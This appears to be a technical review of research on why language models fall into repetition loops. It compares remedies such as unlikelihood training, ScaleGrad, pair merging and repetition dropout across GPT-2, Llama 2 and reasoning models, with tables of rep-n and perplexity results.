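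Some repetition remains in the four samples, which all continue the opening about Robert Boulter. The likelihood model listed sequels to the series *The Bill* up to "The Bill 93", and the ScaleGrad sample ended at the thirty-fifth instalment of "The Man Who Would Never Be King". The self-contrastive model described a varied but implausible career for most of the passage, then had Boulter appear in *The X Factor* every year.

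The perplexity column shows GPT-2 XL's perplexity on the generated text. Guan and Huang use it to measure fluency and treat values close to that of human text as good. With greedy decoding, the low values mostly reflect repetition, so they are weak evidence of fluency. Guan and Huang collected no human judgements. They also don't report how well the trained model predicts human text, and a penalty this strong might well damage that ability.

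The comparison also favours self-contrastive training, because its λ was chosen to bring repetition close to the human rate on the validation set, while unlikelihood training and ScaleGrad used the settings from their original papers. Each result comes from one training run.

With nucleus sampling, they again chose p separately for each model to match the repetition in human text. The self-contrastive model then had a MAUVE score of 0.34 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.21 for the likelihood-trained model. On stories, their scores were 0.90 and 0.89.

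A further test checked whether the model's top prediction on human text was a repeat when the real token was one, this time counting only repeats from the last 64 tokens. Of the repeats that the likelihood model predicted, 33% were wrong, compared with 22% after self-contrastive training. However, self-contrastive training also reduced the share of real repeats that the model identified, from 87% to 74%. ScaleGrad's results were similar, with 24% of predicted repeats wrong and 76% of real repeats identified.

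### How much context repeated tokens need

Guan and Huang attribute the remaining loops to how much context GPT-2 uses. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on WikiText-103 and measured its perplexity with increasing amounts of preceding text, up to 250 tokens. Predictions of new tokens stopped improving after about 50 tokens of context, and predictions of repeated tokens after about 160. GPT-2 Large gave similar results. They conjecture that the model rarely learns how a sentence should differ from those before it, so most of what it learns from longer-range context is repetition.

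Part of this difference follows from defining a repeated token as one that had occurred in the last 250 tokens. A longer context is more likely to include that earlier occurrence, which new tokens don't have.

They tested the conjecture by training GPT-2 small from scratch on three sets of 20,000 texts. With ordinary Wikipedia passages, 60% of greedy continuations ended in loops. With passages made of 30 unrelated sentences, 96% did. When neighbouring sentences were unrelated and shared almost no words, only 1.7% did, and self-reinforcement disappeared, although the model still reused a small stock of sentences. The three sets also differ in how much their text repeats, so the test can't separate the effect of the range of patterns from the effect of repetition in the training text.

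### Which reasoning models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each temperature, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer. An answer counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. These are the shares with greedy decoding:

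| Model | Answers that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

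In each family with models of different sizes, the smaller models looped more. Distillation, which trains a student model on text written by a teacher model, also seems to increase looping. Both OpenThinker3 models looped more than their teacher, QwQ. Pipis and colleagues reason that a student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the difference must come from errors in learning. But QwQ is the only teacher they measured, and its students are much smaller, so the effects of size and distillation are hard to separate.

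Looping decreased as the temperature rose and mostly disappeared at high temperatures. The students' answers were still longer than the teacher's, which suggests that randomness gets a model out of loops without teaching it what to do next. Chen and Wang note that the study kept each model's default truncation of unlikely tokens. Truncation can keep a model in a loop, so it may explain some of the looping at low temperatures above zero.

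Most models looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems, because they often solved a problem and then endlessly repeated a statement that the answer would follow.

Other studies disagree about whether larger models loop less. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found that they do, in failed attempts at AIME problems. *Circular Reasoning* found no significant link between looping and either size or distillation on tasks such as long division to hundreds of digits, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a mild repetition penalty. Looping fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion in its R1-distilled Qwen models, but three sizes of Qwen3 all looped in about 30% of answers. A distilled 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 looped half as often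 as the ordinary one. Size probably helps on some tasks, but how a model was trained can matter more.

### Hard steps and easy repeats

Pipis and colleagues explain the loops by what is hard and what is easy to learn. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training text takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to learn. The right step depends on the problem, and a weak student may be unable to tell which of n possible steps fits. If p is the share of restatements, $q_0$ the probability the student gives to restating, and $q_i$ the probability it gives to step i, its average loss is

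$$-p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

This is lowest at $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$. With five possible steps, each gets 14% and restating gets 30%, so greedy decoding restates. The student then faces the same choice again.

They tested this on an artificial task, with a transformer of about 85 million parameters trained from scratch. (The figures here are from a corrected version of the paper, which fixed an error in this training.) The model reads a map in which five paths lead from a junction, and has to walk from the start to a goal at the end of one path. Only the choice at the junction is hard. In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the model kept returning to the start and reached the goal on 5.5% of maps, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path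 at random.

Shorter paths made the choice learnable, and a 12-layer model trained on them never looped. A 2-layer model returned to the start about 10 times per map, and a 1-layer model about 53 times.

A second experiment produced loops without a hard step. Its training walks chose a path at random and returned to the start only from a dead end. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the five paths, but its small errors tended to favour the same path on every visit, so greedy decoding kept taking it. The second-ranked path also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never chose it, so self-reinforcement can't be the whole explanation. Training on walks that slightly favoured untried paths eliminated the loops.

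Self-reinforcement can make such loops worse. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the model's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as the loop repeated.

Real answers are harder to interpret. In one, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating that the letters of a word were in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues had OpenThinker3 and its teacher, QwQ, each continue the answer 50 times from just before the final loop, at a temperature of 0.7. A language model judged that QwQ found a useful idea in 34 continuations and OpenThinker3 in one. When QwQ continued another of OpenThinker3's answers, it got stuck in the same loop, so the context can make a stronger model loop too. *Circular Reasoning* adds that loops of whole statements tend to follow an impasse, where the model restates the same doubts in different words before it repeats itself exactly.

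### Where the two accounts agree

In both accounts, a repeat is easy to learn and the right continuation is harder, so greedy decoding picks the repeat. Both also imply that a model that has learned more should loop less. Pipis and colleagues saw something like Guan and Huang's learning bias in the map task. After 1% of training, the model's average probability of returning to the start was 0.37, or 0.43 in a variant of the task, when the true value was 0.30. They suggest, as Guan and Huang do, that networks learn simple functions first.

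The two explanations differ on what the model gets wrong. Guan and Huang say it gives repeats too much probability. In the hard-step explanation, the repeat has the right probability, and the model loops because it splits the remaining probability among too many alternatives. A penalty on repeats corrects the first error. In the second case, it distorts a correct probability, and it would be better to help the model learn the hard step. Comparing the total probability the model gives to tokens already in the text with how often writers reuse such tokens would help distinguish the explanations, but neither study reports this comparison for a real language model.

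Neither Guan and Huang nor Pipis and colleagues have shown that the order of learning causes loops in a finished model. Guan and Huang's checkpoint had GPT-2's original training plus one full pass through WikiText-103, so it was well past the stage where a model knows little beyond simple repeats. They didn't try a later checkpoint, and penalising its wrong repeats might have worked just as well. Pipis and colleagues tested their mechanisms only on maps. For real models they propose, but haven't tried, adding short hints to the teacher's text wherever the student has a high loss, whereas the unlikelihood penalty used on Qwen3 acts on the loops themselves. Nobody has tested whether hard steps also explain GPT-2's loops in Wikipedia articles, where it is less clear what a hard step would be.

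## Repetition in the training text and repetition dropout

Two papers look for the cause of loops in the human writing that models train on, rather than in the loss or the order of learning. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, argue mathematically that the way words follow one another in human language makes loops likely. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that GPT-2 produced more repetitive output when trained on more repetitive text. They conclude that repetition in the training text is the common factor behind most other explanations. A 2026 comparison of 17 existing models suggests that the training text can't be the only cause.

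### Text as a chain of words

Fu and colleagues simplify text generation to a chain in which each word depends only on the word before it. Under greedy decoding, each word is then always followed by the same word. If "the" leads to "first", "first" to "battalion", "battalion" to "of", and "of" back to "the", the output repeats "the first battalion of" forever.

With any such chain, greedy decoding either reaches the end-of-text marker or starts to cycle within n steps, where n is the number of words in the vocabulary. This is because a text of n + 1 words must use some word twice, and whatever followed the first use also follows the second.

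Real language models are not chains of this kind. The transformer in Fu and colleagues' own experiments wrote "the 1st Battalion, the 2nd Battalion, the 1st Battalion" under greedy decoding, so the word after "the" depended on more than "the" itself. The argument applies to such a model only if one treats the whole context, not just the last word, as the chain's current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context of K tokens is then a chain with about $T^K$ states.

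GPT-2 has 50,257 to the power of 1,024 possible full contexts, or about $10^{4814}$. Greedy decoding must eventually repeat one and cycle, but this guarantee doesn't explain loops in texts of realistic length. Until the context is full, each step makes the text one token longer, so the chain can't return to an earlier state. The usual test, with 50 tokens of prefix and 100 of continuation, ends before the context is full, so any loops there must come from the probabilities GPT-2 has learned.

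Zekri and colleagues also show that a chain with random sampling settles into the same long-run distribution whatever the prompt, so it eventually leaves every loop, though this may take a very long time. Their toy model, with two tokens and a context of three, needed about 30 steps to settle at a temperature of 2 and 300 at 1, and it had not settled after a million steps at 0.2.

### Average repetition probability and high inflow

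To compare chains, Fu and colleagues define a quantity they call average repetition probability. Let $B_{ij}$ be the probability that word j follows word i, leaving out the end-of-text marker, and let ζ be the share of these probabilities that are above zero. A word then has ζn possible successors on average, and

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

The i-th diagonal entry of $B^k$ is the probability of being back at word i after k steps. The probability of going round twice is the square of that entry, which Fu and colleagues replace with the diagonal entry of $B^{2k}$, a somewhat larger number that is easier to work with. The trace, tr, sums these entries over all words. The denominator averages over the number of paths of length k.

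In a language with two words and no end marker, R is 1 if both words are always equally likely to come next. If each word leads to the other 90% of the time, R is 1.47. Under greedy decoding, each word always leads to the other, so ζn drops to 1 and R is infinite. R therefore rises as the text becomes more predictable, but it isn't literally a probability because it can exceed 1.

Fu and colleagues then derive upper limits on R. One of them falls when the probabilities in B are more even and when the text is more likely to end. This explains why sampling reduces repetition. It also implies that top-k and nucleus sampling, which make the probabilities less even, should increase repetition compared with plain sampling at the same temperature. Chen and Wang later found a more extreme form of this effect, in which the model could not leave a loop under nucleus sampling.

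Another limit depends on a word's inflow, which is the sum of the probabilities with which all the other words lead to it. If 500 words each lead to "the" with a probability of 0.2, they contribute 100 to its inflow. A chain that leaves a word with high inflow soon returns to it, and each return can start a loop. Fu and colleagues argue that high inflow matters, rather than high frequency, although common words usually have both. They conclude that language itself causes repetition.

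The mathematics does not fully support this, because lowering an upper limit on R need not lower R. Repetition did rise with R when they built a chain from the word counts of WikiText-103 and varied the temperature, but that only tests the definition on a chain. They also found more repetition in machine-translated sentences with more high-inflow pairs, but they counted the pairs per sentence, so longer sentences could have more pairs and more repetition.

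The step from chains to real models is the weakest part of the argument. Fu and colleagues represent a real model as a chain whose probabilities change a little at each step, and prove that R then probably changes little too. The proof assumes that these changes are random, independent and zero on average. Self-reinforcement breaks that assumption, because each copy of a sentence shifts the probabilities towards another copy. The proof also requires that, for each word, the squared probabilities of the steps leading to it add up to less than 1. Twelve words that each lead to "the" with a probability of 0.3 exceed that limit (12 × 0.09 = 1.08), so the theorem doesn't cover the high-inflow words that are supposed to cause repetition.

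### Merging word pairs

The theory leads to a remedy that changes the vocabulary but not the loss. Fu and colleagues count how often each word follows another in the training text. If the probability that one word follows another is above a threshold γ, they merge the two into a single new word, so "involved in" becomes "involved==in". They repeat this process until no pair exceeds the threshold or they reach a set number of rounds. Merging removes the most predictable steps from the chain and lowers the inflow of words like "in".

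They tested this on a transformer language model trained on WikiText-103, though not on GPT-2. The readers' scores run from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better text and for less repetition:

| Vocabulary and decoding | Duplicate n-grams | Readers, overall | Readers, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, greedy | 0.733 | 3.64 | 3.34 |
| Ordinary, temperature 0.75 | 0.215 | – | – |
| Ordinary, nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 0.195 | 3.65 | 3.38 |
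| Merged pairs, γ = 0.1, temperature 0.75 | 0.180 | – | – |
| Merged pairs, γ = 0.08, temperature 0.7 | 0.156 | 3.80 | 3.40 |
| Ordinary, plain sampling | 0.092 | – | – |

Merging moderately reduces repetition when the program samples. Fu and colleagues did not test it with greedy decoding, where the loops occur. The readers' scores are hard to trust as a measure of repetition, because readers gave almost the same score to text in which nearly three quarters of the n-grams were duplicates as to text in which one in six were.

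A sample from the merged model still contains a structural loop, in which the same statement repeats with a different month each time. In the sample, a battalion goes to Iraq in March 1971, and the text then repeats that "the battalion was involved in Operation Iraqi Freedom" for April, January, March and April again.

Translations between English and German had little repetition to begin with. Merging with γ = 0.1 lowered their share of duplicate n-grams from 0.033 to 0.028 and left their quality about the same. A stricter threshold of 0.02 halved the repetition but reduced quality somewhat.

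### Sorting the training text by repetition

Li and colleagues used WikiText-103 and samples of the same size from four other collections: web pages, court opinions, medical papers and scientific preprints. They sorted the passages in each collection by rep-2, the share of duplicate two-word sequences, and split the sorted list into six shards of equal word count. They trained a GPT-2 small from scratch on each shard and had it use greedy decoding to continue openings from the collection's full test set.

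In every collection, models trained on more repetitive shards generated more repetitive text. Li and colleagues found that the models' output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training text. In their later results for GPT-2 trained on all of WikiText-103, rep-2 is 0.036 in the human text and 0.471 in the model's, which is 13 times as high, and rep-4 is over a hundred times as high.

Sorting text by repetition also changes other features of the shards. The more repetitive shards probably have more lists, season-by-season sports records and legal formulas, and less narrative. Li and colleagues note that models trained on equally repetitive text from different collections repeated themselves to different degrees, so features other than the rate of repetition also matter.

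The correlation is also less surprising than the amplification, because even a perfect model would repeat more after training on more repetitive text. The increase from a rate of 4% to 47% has to involve decoding. Greedy decoding turns a modest preference for a reused word into constant reuse, even in a model with the right probabilities. Jiang and colleagues' likelihood-trained GPT-2 lost most of its repetition with nucleus sampling. So the training text may create the tendency to repeat, but greedy decoding causes most of the amplification.

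### Repetition dropout

Comparing shards means comparing different texts. To vary the influence of repetition within the same text, Li and colleagues invented repetition dropout, which hides repeated words from the model's attention during training:

1. In each training passage, the program lists every pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs more than once.
2. For each of these pairs, it decides at random whether to hide the pair, with a probability of 0.6.
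3. It blocks attention to the tokens of a hidden pair at all their occurrences, including the first.
4. It makes a new random choice for each layer of the network.

An attention head scores the tokens it can see and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. With repetition dropout, the weights are

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top} + M + M_{\text{rep}}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $QK^{\top}$ holds the scores and β is a constant. The usual mask M blocks tokens that come later in the text. The new mask $M_{\text{rep}}$ is −∞ for hidden tokens and 0 for all others, so a hidden token gets a weight of zero.

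In the passage "We are going to crash. We are going to crash.", each pair of adjacent words within the sentence, such as "We are" or "are going", occurs twice. "We" belongs to only one repeated pair, so each layer hides it with a probability of 0.6. "Going" belongs to two and stays visible only if neither pair is dropped, so each layer hides it with a probability of 0.84. In a GPT-2 with 12 layers, "going" is visible in about two of them on average.

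Training still uses the ordinary likelihood loss, and the model still has to predict every token, hidden or not. Generation uses no mask, so the model can attend to all the repeated words, but it has had little training in using them.

As a control, Li and colleagues hid the same number of tokens at random. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch on all of WikiText-103 and generated 128 tokens after prefixes of 32 tokens, with greedy decoding:

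| Training | rep-2 | rep-4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.471 | 0.326 | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 0.383 | 0.227 | 23.5 |
| Repeated tokens hidden | 0.098 | 0.021 | 28.3 |
| Human text | 0.036 | 0.003 | – |

Hiding repeated tokens removes 93% of the duplicate four-grams. The control, which hides random tokens, removes 31%, perhaps because some of those tokens are repeats too. The difference shows that the choice of tokens matters. Hiding repeated tokens also raises perplexity 29% above the baseline, compared with 7% for the control.

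Li and colleagues found the same pattern in two of the other collections. On court opinions, rep-4 fell from 0.422 to 0.278 with random tokens hidden and to 0.035 with repeated ones hidden, while perplexity rose from 16.1 to 18.9 and 20.7, respectively. On web pages, rep-4 fell from 0.679 to 0.523 and 0.111, while perplexity rose from 80.4 to 91.8 and 107.0. When they varied the probability of hiding a pair on WikiText-103, a higher probability always reduced repetition and raised perplexity.

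"Repetition In Repetition Out" reports fine-tuning only one released GPT-2, the XL model, with three passes through WikiText-103. Its rep-4 was 0.458 after likelihood training and 0.037 with repetition dropout. The paper includes no control with random tokens for this model and gives no perplexity.

The GPT-2 XL samples from the model trained with repetition dropout do not loop, but their content is unreliable. After an opening about a retired footballer who became a sports director in Buffalo, the likelihood-trained model wrote that he was announcer for the Buffalo Bills, then for the Buffalo Braves, then for the Bills again, one year at a time. In the repetition dropout model's continuation, he went to CBS radio to cover a championship game, which the New York Giants won 24–0. Given an opening on Chinese literary criticism, this model wrote that a translation from 1891 "was translated into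 English" in 1904 by a John W. D. Rockefeller.

Li and colleagues collected no reader ratings. MAUVE rose only from 0.497 to 0.522 on GPT-2 small, even though the change removed nearly all the loops.

### The text or the copying?

Repetition dropout leaves the repeats in the training text, and the model is still trained to predict them, but the earlier copies are hidden from the model. The method therefore doesn't change how much repetition the text contains, although Li and colleagues regard it as a way to control that. Their experiment shows that a model loops much less if it is rarely trained to use an earlier copy to predict a later one. This result supports an explanation based on copying mechanisms inside the network about as well as one based on the training text.

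The two explanations may well describe the same process, because repetition in the training text leads a network to develop a copying mechanism. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on web text and varied the share of passages that contained a repeated word pair. The larger this share, the more strongly the models developed induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current text and continue it. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

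Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, took away the reward and left the context alone, the reverse of repetition dropout. They trained models with a billion parameters from scratch and skipped the loss wherever the next token completed a word pair that had already occurred in the text. This affected 31.7% of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, they tested how often the models could continue a random sequence they had just seen:

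| Training | Correct copies | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Loss skipped at random positions | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Loss skipped at repeated pairs | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Here the random control changed almost nothing, so the effect comes from the repeated pairs. Only one of the model's 128 attention heads ever became a strong induction head, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The model could still learn tasks from examples in the prompt when the answer did not appear there.

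They didn't measure rep-4, but they report that the ordinary model tended to repeat itself early in its continuations, and that a language model used as a judge rated the other model's text fluent more often. Perplexity worsens much more than with repetition dropout, since a loss of 3.76 instead of 2.67 corresponds to a threefold increase.

These results are compatible with induction heads contributing to GPT-2's loops, but they do not prove it. The LessWrong experiment found that removing the heads from a trained GPT-2 made repetition worse, but a network that never develops them may differ from one that loses them after training.

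### Why human repetition is worth learning

Hiding repetition in the training text can also keep models from learning useful patterns. To see what models gain from repetition, Li and colleagues sorted repeated word pairs from 300 passages into three groups. About half were grammatical, such as pairs with an article or a preposition. About a quarter were specific to the topic, such as the species name "H. gammarus" in an article on lobsters. The last quarter were fixed expressions such as "pair of", for which English has few alternatives.

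They then hid the earlier occurrence from an ordinary GPT-2 and checked how the probability of the later one changed. It hardly changed for grammatical pairs and fixed expressions, but dropped noticeably for words belonging to the topic. A model can predict "the" after "of" without the earlier occurrence, but it needs earlier text to identify which lobster the article is about.

This accounts for some of the rise in perplexity. Repetition dropout treats all repeated pairs alike, and it most hurts the names and terms that an encyclopedia article needs.

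### Is there one factor behind the other remedies?

Li and colleagues go on to argue that pair merging, unlikelihood, ScaleGrad and DITTO all work for the same reason, namely that each of them penalises repetition in the training text. They tested the idea on two of these methods by restricting the method to words that really are repeated. In a third version, they restricted it to an equally large random selection. These are greedy results for GPT-2 small on WikiText-103:

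| Method | Training words affected | rep-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | – | 0.326 |
| Merging all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 0.284 |
| Merging only the repeated ones | 8.1% | 0.271 |
| Merging a random selection | 8.1% | 0.376 |
| ScaleGrad on all words already used | 100% | 0.044 |
| ScaleGrad only on repeated words | 19.0% | 0.069 |
| ScaleGrad on a random selection | 19.0% | 0.109 |

There is good evidence that pair merging helps because it merges repeated pairs. Merging a quarter of the pairs reduces repetition as much as merging all of them if that quarter is made up of repeated pairs, but merging a random quarter makes repetition worse. High inflow itself seems to have little to do with the effect. The effect is small, though, since even the best version leaves more than four fifths of the repetition under greedy decoding.

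By contrast, penalising real repeats can't be the only reason ScaleGrad works. The full method removes 86% of the repetition. Li and colleagues say that restricting it to repeated words keeps most of the benefit, and this version removes 79%. They rightly call a random selection of earlier words less effective, but it still removes two thirds, even though only a minority of those words can have been repeats. One plausible reading is that any general push towards new words helps, and that aiming the push at repeats helps somewhat more.

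They ran no such test for unlikelihood or DITTO. They argue that the likelihood loss is not to blame, because repetition dropout keeps that loss and still removes most loops. The argument is fair, and results from hyperfitting support it.

They argue that self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive text. GPT-2 also gives topic words in human articles a higher probability the second time they appear. They add that models with repetition dropout don't generate endless loops, but they support this only with sample texts, not with the measurement that Xu and colleagues made with pasted sentences. Guan and Huang provide better evidence. Their GPT-2 showed no self-reinforcement after training on passages whose neighbouring sentences were unrelated and shared almost no words.

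Some of the other remedies don't fit the claim. Sequence-level unlikelihood penalises repeats in the model's own output, and it removed most loops while leaving the model as inclined as before to predict repeats after human text. DITTO trains on artificially repeated text. Both could be called "penalising repetition", but the phrase would then no longer refer to repetition in the original training text. Hyperfitting fits even less well, because Carlsson and colleagues trained on ordinary passages, with whatever repetition those contained, and penalised nothing.

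It is safer to say that repetition in human text is one reason GPT-2 learns to repeat itself, and that limiting what it learns from that repetition is one effective way to reduce loops. Other remedies may work differently.

### Llama 2, OPT and reasoning models

Chat models loop much less than GPT-2 does, and Li and colleagues suspect that this comes from the text used to train them to follow instructions. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on three datasets. One was Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. Another consisted of 50,000 Wikipedia passages rewritten as instructions, and the third combined the two. The models then continued Wikipedia text with greedy decoding:

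| Fine-tuning data | rep-2 of the data | rep-2 of the output | rep-3 of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.478 | 0.420 |
| Alpaca | 0.055 | 0.151 | 0.109 |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 0.097 | 0.416 | 0.356 |
| Wikipedia | 0.103 | 0.541 | 0.498 |

(For rep-4 the Wikipedia model is listed at 0.368, which is hard to square with a rep-3 of 0.498 and may be a misprint.)

The order is as they predicted, but there are only three datasets, and Alpaca differs from Wikipedia in more than its repetition. Its answers are mostly short, and a model that has learned to answer briefly has less chance to fall into a loop. The mixed dataset's repetition rate is much closer to Wikipedia's than to Alpaca's, which suggests that Wikipedia passages make up most of its text. So the experiment shows that the kind of text used in fine-tuning matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that repetition in that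 text is the reason.

In the OPT family, rep-2 fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters and much more slowly after that. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily.

Pipis and colleagues found that several instruction-tuned models hardly looped, in line with Li and colleagues' result. They point out that reasoning models are trained on worked solutions full of backtracking and rechecking, which give them plenty of repetition to learn from. But repetition in the data can't be the only cause of their looping, since both OpenThinker3 models looped more than QwQ, the model whose answers they learned from.

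### Seventeen models compared

Li and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the training text. In the census of 17 released models, Vera Zúñiga could compare different models trained on the same text, because several model families were trained on the Pile.

The census makes each model choose the next token from only the previous two, much like Fu and colleagues' chain, which uses only the previous one. It then counts how many of 96 random starts end with a single token repeating forever. In eight of the 17 models, at least 30% of the starts did so and at least 30% ended at the same token. These eight models come from seven families and five training collections, so the behaviour is common.

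Among models of similar size trained on the Pile, however, only one family behaved like this:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Ends with one token repeating | Ends at the most common final token | That token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 | 46% | 45% | line break |
| RWKV | 430 | 1% | 52% | "time" |
| Mamba | 370 | 1% | 82% | "first" |
| Pythia | 160 | 43% | 43% | line break |
| GPT-Neo | 125 | 5% | 46% | "side" |
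| RWKV | 169 | 0% | 47% | line break |
| Mamba | 130 | 0% | 57% | "The" |

Neither architecture nor size explains the difference. RWKV and Mamba aren't transformers, but GPT-Neo is a transformer from the same laboratory as Pythia. The share was above 36% in all four Pythia models with 70 million to a billion parameters, and no more than about 5% in three GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion.

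The two larger GPT-Neo models reached the line break in 54% and 59% of starts, more often than most of the Pythia models, but didn't stay there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines where such sequences go, and that another, as yet unidentified property of the model determines whether they keep repeating the token they reach.

The census was also used to test the inflow theory. In 12 of the 13 models where the comparison was possible, the most common final token was in the top tenth by inflow. But compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, it had unusually high inflow in only one model, and its typical rank was below the middle. The sequences therefore end at common words, and inflow does not help explain where they end once frequency is taken into account, contrary to what Fu and colleagues had argued. Li and colleagues' merging experiment supports the same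 conclusion.

A further comparison used two versions of Pythia-410M, one trained on the full Pile and one on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. The first model ended with one repeating token on 46% of starts, and the second on 43%. This is weak evidence for or against Li and colleagues' claim, because removing duplicate documents doesn't reduce the repetition within each remaining document, and the second model read much of its smaller collection twice.

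Vera Zúñiga is clear that the census can't refute Li and colleagues, since it only observes finished models, whereas they changed the training and measured the result. Pythia and GPT-Neo also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and many other ways. The census doesn't really contradict Li and colleagues either, because they say themselves that a model's architecture and size may contribute, and that nobody had measured by how much.

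The census also only separates single-token loops from longer ones, so it doesn't show that GPT-Neo loops less than Pythia. A fixed rule that works on the last two tokens must end in a cycle, by the same counting argument as for Fu and colleagues' chain. So when GPT-Neo reaches the line break and moves on, it must eventually enter a loop of two or more tokens. Most of the loops that GPT-2 writes after a Wikipedia opening are phrases and sentences rather than single tokens.

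The two-token context is the most serious limitation. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, repeated the count on six models with longer contexts. With 16 tokens, four of the six no longer had any starts that ended in one repeating token. Putting nine tokens from a table of contents before the two-token context changed the results just as much, and in both directions. The share of starts that ended this way rose from 21% to 98% in Falcon3-1B and fell from 43% to 2% in the version of Pythia-410M trained without duplicate documents. GPT-2 is usually tested with a 50-token prefix, and a difference between model families that nine tokens can erase may not exist at that length.

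## How well the reported results agree

Several research groups have retrained models with one another's methods, nearly always on WikiText-103, so readers can check how much a published gain depends on who measured it. The results for token-level unlikelihood agree closely. For ScaleGrad, one group found almost twice the effect that another did, and for DITTO, the reported effects differ by a factor of almost four.

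The table compares each objective with the likelihood baseline from the same paper, with both decoded greedily. A cut of 36% means rep-4 is 36% lower than the baseline's.

| Objective | Tested by | Model | rep-4, baseline | rep-4, objective | Cut | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level unlikelihood | Welleck and colleagues | 16-layer transformer | 0.442 | 0.283 | 36% | +5% |
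| | Jiang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.509 | 0.339 | 33% | +5% |
| | Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.326 | 0.229 | 30% | 0% |
| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | Welleck and colleagues | 16-layer transformer | 0.442 | 0.058 | 87% | +4% |
| | Su and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.621 | 0.080 | 87% | +17% |
| | Xu and colleagues | 16-layer transformer | 0.442 | 0.076 | 83% | +1% |
| | Jiang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.509 | 0.144 | 72% | +5% |
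| Sequence-level unlikelihood alone | Welleck and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | 0.460 | 0.042 | 91% | +17% |
| | Lagutin and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.550 | 0.056 | 90% | +4% |
| | Welleck and colleagues | 16-layer transformer | 0.442 | 0.137 | 69% | −1% |
| ScaleGrad | Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.326 | 0.044 | 86% | +12% |
| | Xu and colleagues | 16-layer transformer | 0.442 | 0.230 | 48% | +1% |
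| DITTO | Xu and colleagues | 16-layer transformer | 0.442 | 0.220 | 50% | −5% |
| | Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.326 | 0.283 | 13% | – |
| SimCTG loss | Su and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.621 | 0.602 | 3% | −2% |
| | Jiang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.509 | 0.495 | 3% | +1% |

Lin and colleagues reported rep-3 instead of rep-4, and the results for token-level unlikelihood are similar across tests on that measure too. It cut rep-3 by 31% in their test on GPT-2 medium, by 30% in Jiang and colleagues' test and by 27% in Li and colleagues'.

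The table leaves out Xu and colleagues' result for token-level unlikelihood because it may not be a new measurement. They report averages of three runs, and their baseline runs differ noticeably (a standard deviation of 0.014). Yet their figures for the baseline and token-level unlikelihood, 0.442 and 0.283, match Welleck and colleagues' to three decimal places. Their other reductions in repetition are measured against the same baseline, so those are also a little less certain.

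### Settings that could explain the gaps

| | Model at the start | Length of training texts | Prefix and continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welleck and colleagues, Xu and colleagues | Untrained 16-layer transformer | 1,536 words | 50 and 100 words |
| Jiang and colleagues | Released GPT-2 small | 512 tokens | 50 and 100 tokens |
| Lin and colleagues | Released GPT-2 medium | 300 tokens | 50 and 100 tokens |
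| Li and colleagues | Untrained GPT-2 small | 256 tokens | 32 and 128 tokens |

The learning rate at least partly explains why Jiang and colleagues got only 72% with the two unlikelihood penalties together. They first trained with the rate they used for their other models, 0.00001. Repetition fell further than in the table, but many texts broke down into strings like "chin chin chin chin", so they chose a rate ten times lower and accepted more repetition. Su and colleagues got 87% on the same size of GPT-2, but with a much larger rise in perplexity.

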